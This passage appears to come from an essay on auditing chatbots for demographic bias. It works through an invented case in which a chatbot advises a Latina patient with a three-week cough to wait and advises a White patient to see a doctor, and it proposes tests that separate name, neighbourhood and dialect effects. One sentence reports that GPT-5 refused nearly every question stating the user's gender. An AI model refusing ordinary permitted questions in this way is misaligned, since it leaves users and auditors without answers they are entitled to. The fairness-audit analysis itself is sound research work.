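*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that developers study how their choices in building a model affect fairness, or disclose enough for outsiders to do so. Tripathy and Buckmann want audits to combine tests of outputs with steering experiments. Their proposal would need a limit on steering strength, because strong enough steering in almost any direction could reverse a model's decisions, and nearly every model would then fail.

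### One user, three cues

Suppose Guadalupe Hernández, the patient from the opening example, asks a chatbot about a cough that has lasted three weeks. Her name is in the chatbot's memory, she writes in Chicano English, and she mentions that she lives in Boyle Heights. The chatbot advises her to rest and wait. Emily Baker, who lives in a mostly White neighbourhood, describes the same cough in standard English, and the chatbot advises her to see a doctor.

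One pair of answers is weak evidence because a model's answers vary from run to run. In this invented example, an auditor runs each version 100 times and then changes one cue at a time, starting from Emily's version.

| Cue changed to match Guadalupe | Answers that recommend a doctor |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| Name | 83 |
| Neighbourhood | 78 |
| Dialect | 74 |
| All three | 66 |

The model would advise Guadalupe to wait 34 times out of 100 and Emily 16 times. That gap is large enough to take seriously, but Guadalupe can't tell from one conversation whether her identity made a difference, because Emily would sometimes get the same advice.

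The drops for the separate cues are 1, 6 and 10, which total 17, almost the whole gap. Three unrelated effects could produce these numbers, but so could a single inferred group, if each cue moved the internal state a little further along one direction and the advice changed with it. Tonneau and colleagues found that cues for the same group often produce different patterns of answers, so the auditor can't treat the cues as interchangeable. Asking the model directly how it treats Latino users may not help, since GPT-5 refused nearly every question that stated the user's gender.

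There are at least four explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers that she is Latina and applies a stereotype | Learn a direction for the group from stated labels in unrelated prompts, erase it, and compare with erasing a random direction | The gap shrinks for all three cues, and much more than with the random direction |
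| The place name carries real information, such as access to clinics | State in both prompts that the user has insurance and a clinic nearby | The neighbourhood's drop disappears |
| The model understands the dialect less well | Add the symptoms as a list in standard English, and keep the dialect in the rest of the message | The dialect's drop disappears |
| The model reacts to an informal style | Rewrite Emily's message in casual standard English of the same length and reading level | Emily's score falls by about as much as it does with the dialect |

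The name needs its own control. Replacing "Guadalupe" with other names common among Latinos, as in the mortgage placebo, would show how much the advice varies between names within one group. The name's effect in this example, a drop of 1 in 100, is probably noise.

Place names can carry information that matters for health. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes a study in which a language model extracted seizure outcomes from medical records, and patients from lower-income zip codes had worse outcomes. A doctor might reasonably take this as a reason to recommend an earlier check-up, but not as a reason to advise waiting. So even when a place name is informative, the auditor has to check whether the advice changed in the direction the information supports. Recorded crime raised a similar problem in the neighbourhood ratings.

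The dialect is the hardest cue to interpret because three of the four explanations involve it. Elle's models solved fewer problems in African American English, so poor comprehension is plausible, but nobody has shown that the same holds for symptoms in Chicano English. The auditor has to test the list of symptoms and the casual rewrite separately, because if both changed at once and the gap closed, either could be the cause.

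More than one explanation can also be true at once. The auditor might find that the list of symptoms recovers 6 of the 18 points, the statement about insurance recovers 5, and erasing the group direction recovers 9. The total of 20 can exceed 18 because two of the tests may recover the same points, for example if a neighbourhood's name suggests both poor access to clinics and the group that lives there.

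Outsiders can run every test except the erasure on a closed model such as GPT-5. Even if they rule out the other explanations, the remaining gap could come from a direct association between the dialect and careless advice rather than from an inferred group.

Guadalupe gets worse advice whether the model misreads her symptoms or applies a stereotype, but fixing one problem would not fix the other. More training text in Chicano English could help the model understand her symptoms, and erasing a direction for race could help with the stereotype.
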